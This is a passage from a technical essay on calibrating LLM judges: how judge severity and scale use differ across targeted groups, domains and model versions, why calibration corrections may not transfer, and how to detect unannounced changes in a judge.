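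A second analysis replaced $\mu_{ij}$ with a term for each combination of model and targeted group, and 82 of these 126 terms were significant. This analysis used 5,990 comments and the first used only 70, so it could detect smaller effects. The result therefore doesn't show that targeted groups matter more than questions.

The effect of these terms on a comparison depends on whether they run in the same direction for every model. All nine models had a lower threshold for rating comments about Muslims as hateful than their general severity predicted. This affects comparisons between models and people, but much of it may cancel in comparisons between models. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds and the less capable ones had lower thresholds. A calibration set made up mostly of such comments would make the capable models look too severe relative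 to the others, and a correction based on it would distort scores for comments about other groups.

### Which items judges find hard

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* gives reason to doubt that choosing calibration items human graders agree on would avoid these problems. In the study, 17 open-weight models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters graded 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Eight people had already graded the same summaries.

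The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each group and measured how far the actual grades lay from the grades the model expected:

$$H_{id} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} |g_{rid} - \hat g_{rid}|$$

Here $g_{rid}$ is the grade that rater $r$ gives summary $i$ on criterion $d$, $\hat g_{rid}$ is the expected grade, and $R$ is the number of raters. The researchers call $H_{id}$ residual hardness. It is high when raters grade a summary in ways that its quality, the criterion and the raters' severity don't explain.

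Human and LLM estimates correlated at 0.37 for quality but only 0.15 for residual hardness. With only the three expert graders and the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was 0.09 for hardness. Averages over a few raters are noisy, which would keep the hardness correlations low even if people and models found the same cases difficult.

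The differences between criteria are harder to attribute to noise. The study called a case hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters:

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

A summary is consistent if it agrees with its source article. LLM judges may score an item's consistency differently even when people score it alike, so it's worth testing candidate items on several judges before choosing a set.

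### Differences that all the judges miss

Judges can also agree because they all overlook the same thing. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims. Some edits changed only features such as formality or length, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed what was claimed, and human annotators had confirmed that these should change the verdict.

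The study reports how often each judge's verdict stays the same after a harmless edit and how often it changes after a meaningful one. Both measures are necessary because a judge that gives every claim the same verdict scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. To compare the judges fairly, the researchers asked them for graded scores and chose cutoffs that kept at least 90% of verdicts unchanged after harmless edits. At those cutoffs, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones.

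All seven judges responded more to changes in a claim's scope than to changes in its strength, by 12 percentage points on average. For example, if the claim is that a method "may improve" performance in one river basin, extending it to all basins widens its scope, while replacing "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves" makes it stronger.

These edits were deliberately small, so 31.9% isn't an estimate of how often judges detect errors in ordinary work. But the result matters for calibration items that differ in only one respect. If two items differ mainly in how strongly they state their claims, every judge may score them too close together. The judges' grades would then agree well, so comparing the judges would not reveal the problem.

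### Why calibration grades can't identify the problem

A little algebra shows how misperception gets mixed up with a failure of response consistency. Leave out noise and suppose that the judge has a slope of 1. Its grades are then

$$\text{live grade} = a + q + d \qquad\qquad \text{calibration grade} = a + t + e$$

Here $a$ is the judge's offset, $q$ is the true quality of the live item, and $t$ is the true quality of the calibration item. The term $d$ is any extra generosity toward live work, and $e$ is the amount by which the judge overrates the calibration item. Subtracting the second grade from the first gives

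$$(a + q + d) - (a + t + e) = (q - t) + d - e$$

The offset has gone, as intended, but the result differs from the true gap $q - t$ by $d - e$.

For example, suppose that the calibration item's true quality is 5 and the judge gives it a 6. The judge gives a live answer an 8. The correction subtracts one point and returns 7. Here are three explanations that fit these grades equally well:

| Explanation | $a$ | $d$ | $e$ | True quality of the live answer | Error in the corrected grade |
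|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is lenient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| It overrates the calibration item | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | −1 |
| It is lenient, and more so with live work | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | +1 |

The judge's written reasons might offer a hint, but the grades themselves can't tell us which row is true.

We can also add a point to $a$ and subtract one from both $d$ and $e$ without changing any grade. For example, a judge that grades everything one point too high can be described as lenient, or as overrating both kinds of item by a point. The correction removes this error either way, so only the difference $d - e$ affects the corrected grade.

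### What extra data can show

Adding calibration items of known quality reveals part of the problem. If item $k$ has true quality $t_k$, subtracting it from the judge's grade leaves

$$a + e_k$$

Comparing these numbers shows whether the judge overrates some items more than others. But if it overrates all of them by one point, the extra point looks like leniency. The survey tests have a similar limitation. The strict test fixes one vignette at zero, so it can't detect a shift in a group's perception of every vignette.

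Adding calibration items averages out random errors, but not errors with a common cause. For example, a judge that can't recognize false citations will overrate essays that contain them, no matter how many it scores.

Sometimes we know which items are better but not by how much. This may be enough to show that a judge has reversed two items, but not that it has doubled the gap between them.

Having two judges grade the same live items, as in the earlier checks, is more informative. The quality of a live item cancels when we subtract judge B's grade from judge A's, as does the quality of a calibration item:

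$$\text{gap on live items} = (a_A - a_B) + (d_A - d_B)$$

$$\text{gap on calibration items} = (a_A - a_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

The difference between the two gaps is the error that would remain in a comparison between the judges after the calibration correction. We don't need to know whether $d$ or $e$ caused it. If the shared live items are representative, we can estimate the correction from them and apply it to the other live items.

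Measuring errors that both judges share still requires outside scores. If we have such scores for some live and some calibration items, a judge's average error is $a + d$ on the live items and $a + e$ on the calibration items. Subtracting the second from the first gives $d - e$ for that judge alone.

Human scores are the usual choice for outside scores, but they aren't always good evidence of quality. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that read only the surface form of the answers and tested them on five public sets of labels. Given the same pairs of answers as a judge, the predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels. They matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. Where possible, outside scores should rest on something checkable, such as whether a program runs or a citation exists.

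### Checking the items

We can get items of known order in a practical way by taking good answers and adding one factual error to a copy of each. The two versions of an answer match in length, style and author, and we know which is better without asking anyone to score them. Suppose a judge's repeated scores for the same version have a standard deviation of half a point, and it grades each version ten times. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.22 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the flawed version averaging half a point higher. If the two averages are the same, the judge has probably missed the error or given it no weight.

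A judge that reverses many pairs may be unsuited to the task, but if many judges reverse the same pair, the items probably need work. In the WHO vignettes about self-care, 36% of respondents swapped the third and fourth vignettes, while fewer than 10% swapped any other neighboring pair. *Promises and Pitfalls* singles out those two vignettes for revision.

The planted errors should resemble the ones in live work. An absurd error would be easy for every judge to notice, but their agreement about the item wouldn't show how they treat subtler mistakes. Survey researchers face a similar trade-off. According to *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, detailed descriptions help people understand a vignette in the same way, but may make the person in it seem so different from the respondent that response consistency suffers.

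Leaving out one item at a time can reveal problems that don't change the order. We estimate the gap between two judges from all the other items, use it to predict the gap on the omitted item, and compare the prediction with the actual gap. In this invented example, judge A grades each item higher than judge B:

| Item left out | Actual gap | Average gap on the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
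| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.55 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.45 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.525 | −0.625 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.975 | +2.125 |

Item 5 stands out. We would add 1.4 points to judge B's grades if we used all five items, but just under 1 if we left out item 5. If the judges have different slopes, the predictions should come from a fitted line. Otherwise, very good and very bad items may look suspicious only because they are at the ends of the scale.

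Deleting item 5 is right if the item itself is faulty, for example because its wording is ambiguous. But the item may instead reveal a real difference between the judges. For example, judge B might underrate item 5 because it is the only item with a false citation and only judge B detects the error. If live work also contains false citations, deleting the item would make the calibration set look more consistent but leave the live comparison as biased as before. It would be better to add more items with false citations and estimate a separate gap for them.

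Even when deletion is justified, the remaining items will agree better partly because we removed the ones that disagreed. To test the shortened set fairly, we need new items that we didn't use to decide what to delete.

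## Can scores be compared across domains?

A company that has calibrated a judge on essays and wants to use it on code too needs to know whether the correction for essays also works for code. It may also want to know whether a corrected 7 for an essay means the same as a corrected 7 for a program, which is a different problem.

The straight-line model separates the two if we let a judge's offset and slope depend on the domain $d$:

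$$g_{ij} = a_{jd} + b_{jd}\,q_i + e_{ij}$$

A correction carries over from one domain to another if $a_{jd}$ and $b_{jd}$ are about the same in both, which we can test with human scores for some work in each. But if we add a constant $c$ to the quality of every program and subtract $b_{jd}c$ from every judge's offset $a_{jd}$ for code, the grades stay the same. We therefore can't use the grades to work out which level of code quality matches which level of essay quality. Human scores don't solve this problem either if writing teachers score the essays and engineers score the code, because each group sets its own standard.

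In testing, linking means placing scores from different judges or tests on one scale. Equating is the strict form of linking, in which the scores become interchangeable. It is a sensible goal for two judges that grade essays with the same rubric. It makes no sense for essays and code, because an employer hiring a programmer couldn't use an essay score in place of a coding score, even after careful conversion.

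Scores can still be linked in a weaker way, for example by giving the same score to an essay that beats 80% of essays and a program that beats 80% of programs. This only compares each piece of work with others in its own pool. If schoolchildren wrote the essays and professional engineers wrote the programs, equal scores would hide a large difference in skill.

### Does a correction carry over?

Eleven of Sunkavalli's judges graded both the Portuguese and the English essays. The change in severity between the two ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores across judges. The exploratory analysis flagged five of the eleven as grading differently in the two settings.

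Two judges show what this could do to a correction. The table gives their average distance from the human scores as a percentage of the score range, with the four English sets averaged. The last row applies each judge's Portuguese correction to its English grades:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese essays | +3.0% | −18.9% | 21.9 |
| English essays | −19.1% | −18.4% | 0.7 |
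| English essays, Portuguese correction | −22.1% | +0.5% | 22.6 |

The judges were almost equally severe on the English essays, but the borrowed correction would move their scores apart by more than a fifth of the scale.

By the same arithmetic, the average distance of all eleven judges below the human scores would shrink from 19% to 11% of the range, since nearly all of them were too harsh in both languages. But the standard deviation of their severity would rise from 5% to 7%, making their scores less comparable with one another.

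The comparison doesn't show why severity changed, because the two collections differ in language, rubric structure, score scale, student population and genre. Their human scores also come from different kinds of graders, and the judges may have seen more of one collection than the other in training.

Rubric structure alone can have a large effect on severity. When the judges gave 125 of the ENEM essays one overall score instead of five competency grades, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, or very roughly −140 to +75 points out of 1000. For several judges, this was as large as the shifts flagged in the comparison between languages. The similarity between the two ranges doesn't show that rubric structure explains the shift between languages, because different judges may lie at the ends of each range.

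Changing only the topic matters much less. On the ENEM essays, a judge's severity varied by topic with a standard deviation of only 16 points, so a correction fitted on one topic should work reasonably well on another. Severity varied more across the English tasks, which also had different rubrics and scales. Qwen3-32B graded below the human raters by 1% of the score range on set 8 and by 32% on set 7. For calibration, a "domain" may therefore be as narrow as one kind of essay with one rubric.

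Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether corrections transfer across eight domains, including mathematics, code, summarization and reading comprehension. Their thirteen judges stated the probability that an answer was correct, without using a rubric. These probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections in one domain and applied them in another, testing 1,176 combinations in all.

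One of the corrections, Platt scaling, fits a straight line to the log-odds, adjusting both offset and slope. When the researchers fitted it on another domain, it did harm 34% of the time. Temperature scaling, which adjusts only the slope, did harm 9% of the time when fitted on just 16 labeled answers from the new domain. Some of this difference may be due to the simpler method rather than the local labels. All but one of the judges were small models, with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

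Afrin and Shihab tested whether a simple statistic, the difference between two domains in the share of correct answers, predicts how badly a correction fails when carried from one domain to the other. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and only 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers.

This statistic can mislead. Suppose a corrected judge gives half the answers a 75% chance of being correct and the other half a 25% chance. In one new domain, these probabilities are exactly right. In another, 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct, so each probability is off by 50 percentage points. Half of all the answers are correct in both domains, even though the judge's probabilities are right in only one.

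Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration in a new domain from unlabeled work alone, unless it makes assumptions about how the domains are related. Someone therefore has to label some of the new work. Those labels are better used to fit a new correction than to test the old one, because the paper's formal test for rejecting a borrowed correction had only a 13% chance of detecting a failure even with 1,024 labels.

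### How much scale use is general?

People's use of a rating scale is partly consistent across topics. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate things that are the same for everyone, such as the darkness of a circle or the memory problems described in a short vignette. From 388 such questions on 60 topics, they estimated that about three-fifths of the variance in scale use was general, meaning that someone who gives high numbers to circles tends to give high numbers to other things too. Even a perfect correction for this tendency would leave two-fifths of the variance, so the standard deviation of differences in scale use would still be 63% as large as before.

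Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for LLM judges. It would require many judges and many domains. Sunkavalli's figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between the judges' severity on the Portuguese essays and their average severity on the English ones. With eleven judges, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

Benjamin and colleagues describe a trade-off between general and specific calibration items. People have little room to disagree about what a gray circle shows, so vignette equivalence is plausible. But they may rate circles differently from how they rate their satisfaction with life, in which case response consistency fails. For a judge, simple arithmetic problems would be like the circles. We can be sure which answers are right, but we may learn little from the judge's grades for them about how it grades essays.

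*Anchoring vignette* (Chen, 2022) studied personality questionnaires with samples from China and the United States and found that vignettes written for a particular domain gave more valid corrections than general ones.

### From conversations between strangers to calls with AI

Züfle and colleagues fitted their corrections on long conversations between strangers and then applied them to 200 voice calls about airline bookings. In each call, a person either booked a flight for two or rescheduled one passenger. One of four AI systems or a human agent handled the call. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between different judges' score distributions:

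| What the judges scored | Before correction | Matching mean and spread | Line with the smallest Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 1.44 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| How human the agent sounded | 3.08 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| How well it did the task | 2.31 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

After correction, the judges' score distributions were much more alike, even on the two questions that the calibration conversations had no scores for. But the test compares the judges only with each other. Without human scores on the same scale, it can't show whether the corrected scores are at the right level.

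Some of the improvement is probably mechanical. The human scores for the 32 calibration conversations have a standard deviation of only 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1, so matching that spread will tend to compress a judge's scores. Halving every score would halve the distances without making the judges agree any better about the calls. Giving every call a score of 0.785, the average for the calibration conversations, would reduce the distances to zero, but the scores would no longer distinguish one call from another.

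Human raters had also compared the calls in pairs, which provides a check on the judges' rankings:

| | Better at the task | Sounded more human |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the shorter call | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Best judge | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| Worst judge | 38.4% | 37.9% |
| A human rater compared with the others | 84.2% | 86.7% |

Most of the judges did no better than the rule that picks the shorter call, and the worst one was wrong more often than right. The corrections can't help with this, since they leave each judge's ranking unchanged.

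In the conversations between strangers, length was instead a sign of success. When one of two conversations was highly successful and the other was not, the successful one had the longer transcript 83.2% of the time. Two strangers may talk longer because they are enjoying themselves, while a booking call may run long because something has gone wrong. A judge that rewards length could therefore appear accurate on the calibration conversations and then misjudge the calls.

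### What would make two 7s equal?

We can match score levels across domains only if both sets of scores measure the same quality. "Overall quality" may be too vague for this. Benjamin and colleagues raise a similar concern about life satisfaction. People who weigh the parts of life differently may not rank the same lives in the same order, so Benjamin and colleagues find narrower questions easier to compare.

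Survey researchers usually write separate vignettes for each domain and correct each domain's ratings separately. Voňková and Hullegie (2011), in *Is the anchoring vignette method sensitive to the domain*, studied memory and concentration, breathing, and mobility among older Europeans. In the version of the study in Voňková's thesis, every mobility vignette brought self-ratings closer to an objective measure, while the results for memory and, apparently, breathing depended on the choice of vignette. So success in one domain is weak evidence that the method will work in another. The study also gives no reason to think that a "severe" memory problem is as bad as a "severe" mobility problem, even though the questions used the same answer options.

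A shared outcome can provide a common scale. Voňková describes a 2007 study of work disability by Kapteyn and colleagues, with vignettes about pain, emotional problems and heart disease. Respondents rated how much each problem limited the work a person could do, so conditions as different as back pain and depression could be rated on the same scale. Americans applied a tougher standard than the Dutch, especially for pain and emotional problems. Because this difference varied by domain, scale use still needs to be checked in each domain, even when the outcome is shared.

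For essays and code, the outcome could be the time a skilled person needs to make the work usable. We would have people repair a sample of each, record how long it takes, and fit a separate map from grades to minutes. The results might look like this invented example:

| Corrected grade | Repair time for an essay | Repair time for a program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 7 | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
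| 9 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |

Here a 7 for an essay corresponds to a 9 for code. The comparison is meaningful, but it only covers repair time. A bug that nobody notices adds no repair time but may still destroy a customer's data. Matching the scores by repair cost would also give a different result if an engineer's hour costs more than an editor's. Matching them by usefulness to the client might give yet another.

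Expert standard setting instead ties a score to a decision. A panel of editors and a panel of engineers could each identify work that is just good enough to use without changes, and both could call that level 7. A 7 would then support the same decision in both domains. Making an 8 for an essay equal to an 8 for code would require the panels to agree on a second standard. The panels can also differ in severity, as judges do. A concrete description of the standard would help, as would a few members who know both fields well enough to sit on both panels.

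Bridging items are pieces of work that judges can score in both domains, such as a programming tutorial with an explanation and working code. If a judge gives the explanation a 6 on the writing rubric and the code an 8 on the programming rubric, the code may be better than the writing or the writing rubric may be stricter, and there is no way to tell which from the scores alone. Scoring more tutorials wouldn't help without some reason to believe that their explanations and code are equally good on average.

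Bridging works better when both scores measure the same quality. When Sunkavalli's judges graded the same ENEM essays with two rubric formats, the essays couldn't account for the difference in scores. A translated essay could link two languages similarly if the translation neither improved nor weakened it. A bridge between essays and code could link a criterion that applies to both, such as clarity of explanation, but it would leave the rest of the two rubrics unconnected.

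### Why domains usually need separate scores

Without a shared outcome or a common standard, it is safer to report a score for each domain. Combined figures can also hide how well the judges are working. The agreement of 0.853 between people and LLM judges that Li and colleagues found on the 0–5 scale, for example, pools very different results:

| Task | Agreement (intraclass correlation) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
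|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 10.2% |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 13.0% |
| News summaries | 0.582 | 10.0% |
| Open-ended chatbot questions | 0.517 | 8.5% |

The average gap was smallest for the chatbot questions, where agreement was lowest. This can happen when answers are close in quality, because small errors then obscure the differences between them. The twelve human graders still agreed well with one another on those questions (0.90), while the six LLM judges did not (0.63). With only 25 items per task, the exact figures are uncertain, but someone choosing a judge for chatbot answers would learn little from the pooled 0.853.

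Averaging an LLM judge's scores across domains can change which model wins. Suppose human graders rate model A 2 points above model B on essays and 1.5 points below it on code, so A has the higher average. A judge with a slope of 0.5 for essays and 1 for code would put A only 1 point ahead on essays and 1.5 points behind on code, so B would win. Correcting each domain separately would fix the slopes, but how much weight each domain should get would still depend on what the user needs the models for. Publishing the separate scores lets users choose their own weights.

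## Can scores be compared across model generations?

The judge, the graded models, or both may change between model generations. A change of judge is easier to study because the new judge can regrade old outputs.

### Five version changes on the same essays

Sunkavalli's twelve judges included five pairs in which one model was a newer version or generation of the other. Both judges in each pair graded the same 977 ENEM essays:

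| Change of judge | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | .51 → .51 | .32 → .36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | .51 → .53 | .36 → .25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | .55 → .56 | .36 → .35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47 → .50 | .18 → .33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | .50 → .53 | .38 → .38 |

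All five shifts were statistically significant at the 1% level after allowing for the number of comparisons. They followed no obvious pattern. Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next. The 133-point drop is about two-thirds of a grade step on each of the five competencies.

The correlations, which don't measure severity, barely moved. Kappa clearly changed for four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay flat too.

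These results apply to the models as one hosting platform served them. A provider can change the software that runs a model or the weights behind a model's name, and Sunkavalli couldn't tell these two kinds of change apart.

In Sunkavalli's simulation, switching a school's LLM judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowers the average score by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even though the students write exactly as well as before. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removes almost all of this drop on average, but the remaining error in any one school has a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

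That is much less than the 16 points or so of error in a single offset estimated from 100 essays. The likely reason is that both versions graded the same calibration essays, so the human scores cancel when we compare the two offsets:

$$(\bar h - \bar g_{\text{new}}) - (\bar h - \bar g_{\text{old}}) = \bar g_{\text{old}} - \bar g_{\text{new}}$$

Only the difference between the two versions' grades for the same essay remains, and it varies less than the difference between a judge's grade and a human's. With a separate set of 100 essays for each version, the error would be about 22 points.

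### Changes in order and resolution

An average score can't show whether a judge's new version ranks work in the same order as the old one, or whether it can tell good work from bad. Zhang and Yang tested this on machine-learning research proposals, using three pairs of models as judges: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. All six have downloadable weights, so the researchers could fix the exact version of each.

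In their model of a judge, introduced earlier, the score of proposal $x$ is $s_v(x) = g_v(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v)$, where $z(x)$ holds the assessments on each criterion. A new version can change the offset $b_v$, the weights $w_v$ or the function $g_v$, and each change needs a different response:

| What changes | Effect on the scores | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Origin ($b_v$) | Scores shift in one direction and keep their order | Calibrate |
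| Order ($w_v$) | Some pairs of proposals swap places | Regrade the old work |
| Resolution ($g_v$ becomes nearly flat) | Different proposals get the same score | Withhold the new judge |

The next table gives shifts and separation in standard deviations, and rank agreement as Kendall's tau. Separation is the gap between a judge's grades for proposals known to be sound and its grades for proposals known to be flawed.

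| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on 48 calibration items | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on the larger pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Old version's rank agreement with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Each version's agreement with itself | 0.70 and 0.68 | 0.70 and 0.82 | 0.34 and 0.76 |
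| Pairs tied under the new version | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Zhang and Yang tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Two of the three new versions were more lenient. The third, Gemma, was stricter, but the difference was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

Qwen's scores come closest to shifting by a constant amount between versions. The new version was more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals, by 0.23, 0.37 and 0.41 standard deviations respectively. It also separated sound from flawed proposals better than the old version did.

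Gemma's average shift was small because larger shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 with the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, but 0.20 more lenient with the middle third and 0.43 more lenient with the top third. Zhang and Yang treat this change of sign as the clearest evidence that the new version orders proposals differently. But it could also mean that Gemma 4 spreads its scores more widely, which would lower weak proposals' scores and raise strong ones' without changing their order. The rank agreement is better evidence of reordering. It was 0.51 between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, but at least 0.70 between each model's own two rounds of grades.

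The new version of Mistral no longer distinguishes between most items in the pool. It gave 93% of them the same score, so describing it as 0.45 standard deviations more lenient would be misleading. Its high agreement with itself doesn't show that it is reliable, because a judge that gives almost everything one score will tend to repeat that score.

The new Mistral still wrote different reasons for each proposal. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, so the failure was in converting its assessment into a score. Changing the temperature hardly helped. Rewording the prompt raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still below the old version's 0.94.

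The collapse was also specific to proposals. The same judges reviewed 48 pieces of code, half with a planted bug. Mistral 3.2 was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor but separated good code from bad almost as well. Qwen, which had clearly shifted on proposals, showed no clear shift on code. Developers therefore need to check a new version in every domain where they use it.

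Including the same facts about each proposal in both versions' prompts narrowed the gap between the versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. Another model had extracted the facts, and they covered only about 5% of the defects that human reviewers had identified, so an expert's notes might work better.

The judges' written reasons suggest that the versions often assess quality differently. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the two versions' reasons for each proposal whose score had moved by at least a point. It classified 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral as essentially the same assessment with a different score. In the remaining cases, a correction for scale use would not address the cause of the score change. These percentages are rough because nobody checked that model's comparisons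 against human ones.

### Why a map can repair the average but not the order

Here is an invented example with four proposals. The new judge's average is one point higher, so we add a point to each old score:

| Proposal | Old score | Old score plus 1 | New score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The averages now match, but three of the four scores are still wrong. A more flexible map wouldn't fix this. B and C had the same old score, so any map based on that score gives them the same new one, but the new judge scores them three points apart. The map would also have to lower B below A, which an increasing map can't do.

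The algebra shows where the errors come from. If $g_v$ leaves the scores unchanged for both versions, the difference between them is

$$s_{\text{new}}(x) - s_{\text{old}}(x) = (w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})^\top z(x) + (b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}})$$

Adding a constant removes the last term because it is the same for every proposal, but it doesn't remove the first term, which depends on the proposal's strengths and weaknesses.

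Zhang and Yang prove the general result that if the new weights aren't a multiple of the old ones and the proposals vary enough on every criterion, some pairs of proposals must change order. No increasing function of the old scores can then order every pair correctly.

Their data fit this. A straight-line correction fitted to 80 proposals drawn at random from the pool typically removed 81% of Qwen's average gap but only 25% of Gemma's. For both families, even a line fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in individual proposals' gaps.

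The original calibration items gave worse results. Gemma 3 had graded all of them between 6 and 8, which is too narrow a range to estimate a slope. A line fitted to 24 of them had a slope of 2.5. Applying it to other proposals increased the average gap from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations.

### Calibrate, rescore or withhold

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on calibration items before using it, which takes about 200 calls. The test has three steps:

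1. Withhold the new judge if it gives more than half the items the same score, or if its separation of sound and flawed items is below 0.30 standard deviations.
2. Regrade the old work, or keep the old judge, if the two versions agree on the ranking less well than either agrees with itself.
3. Calibrate if the two versions make different pass/fail decisions on more than 10% of the items.

The order of the steps matters because calibration is pointless if the new judge can't distinguish between items. About 24 items were enough to classify a working judge reliably, provided the set included both sound and flawed items. With eight items chosen at random, the researchers couldn't calculate the separation in 62% of draws.

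They settled on these thresholds after seeing most of the results for the first three pairs, so the real evidence comes from two later trials. In the first, GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 and was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the calibration items. It separated sound from flawed items well, but the two versions disagreed on 12.5% of pass/fail decisions, so the test indicated that calibration was needed. When both versions graded 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and they disagreed on 33% of decisions before calibration and 19% after.

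In the second trial, DeepSeek's V4 Pro replaced the smaller V4 Flash and was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient. Separation improved. The two versions disagreed on 16.7% of decisions, and the test again recommended calibration. Nobody regraded a larger pool, so how much calibration would have helped is unknown.

The trials support the test less than they seem to because they used fixed thresholds only for the first and third steps. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed with each other at 0.85 on the ranking of the calibration items, while their agreement with themselves was 0.89 and 0.92. The test should therefore have recommended regrading under the second step, as it should for Qwen. This step is probably too strict as written, since two versions of a judge will rarely agree as well as one version does with itself. It needs a margin for differences too small to matter.

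If the old answers still exist, regrading them may be simpler than deciding which correction to trust. At Li's price per call, regrading 10,000 answers costs about $16. Both years' answers then have scores from the same judge, so the change of version no longer affects the comparison. Regrading doesn't help with decisions already made using the old scores.

### Is the newer judge better?

A new judge can be an improvement and still produce scores that aren't comparable with old ones. Of Zhang and Yang's six judges, Gemma 4 agreed best with human reviewers about the soundness of the proposals, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. Yet Gemma 4's ranking differed more from its predecessor's than Qwen 3.6's did from its own predecessor's.

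Newer or larger judges aren't always better. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets with human labels. No MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before it. For Qwen3, the only step up in size that brought a clear gain was from the smallest model to the next, and only on two of the datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs of answers, this step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%.

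A change in scores can also come from the software that reads the judge's output. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of it, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. A new version of a judge may format its answers differently, so it's worth saving the raw output and counting unreadable answers for each version.

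### Detecting unannounced changes

In the cases so far, the developer knew that the judge had changed. To detect unannounced changes in grading, Sunkavalli had every judge grade the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start, middle and end of data collection. The check instead caught the provider's withdrawal of Claude Sonnet 4.

Sunkavalli also calculated how many essays a developer would need to regrade to detect each of the five version changes. With 20 essays, a test on the paired grades would detect each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift would take about 100 essays. The differences between two versions' grades for the same essay had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. Even at 47 points, the standard error of the average difference is 10.5 points with 20 essays, so a 19-point shift is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100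 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points.

This works for an occasional check, but a company that runs a test at the 5% level after every new grade risks a false alarm each time. Li simulated this common practice on data in which nothing had changed, and it raised false alarms in 75% of the runs.

Li's alternative works like a gambler's account that bets on the judge having changed. The account starts at 1. Whenever the judge regrades a calibration item, we multiply the balance by

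$$1 + \lambda_i(G_i - G_0)$$

Here $G_i$ is the gap between the judge's grade and the human label, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $G_0$ is the average gap when monitoring began. The stake $\lambda_i$ may depend only on earlier results. This account grows if the judge becomes more lenient, and a second account with the sign reversed grows if the judge becomes harsher.

If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the balance isn't expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how often we look. Five grading criteria and two directions make ten accounts, so sounding an alarm when any account reaches 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

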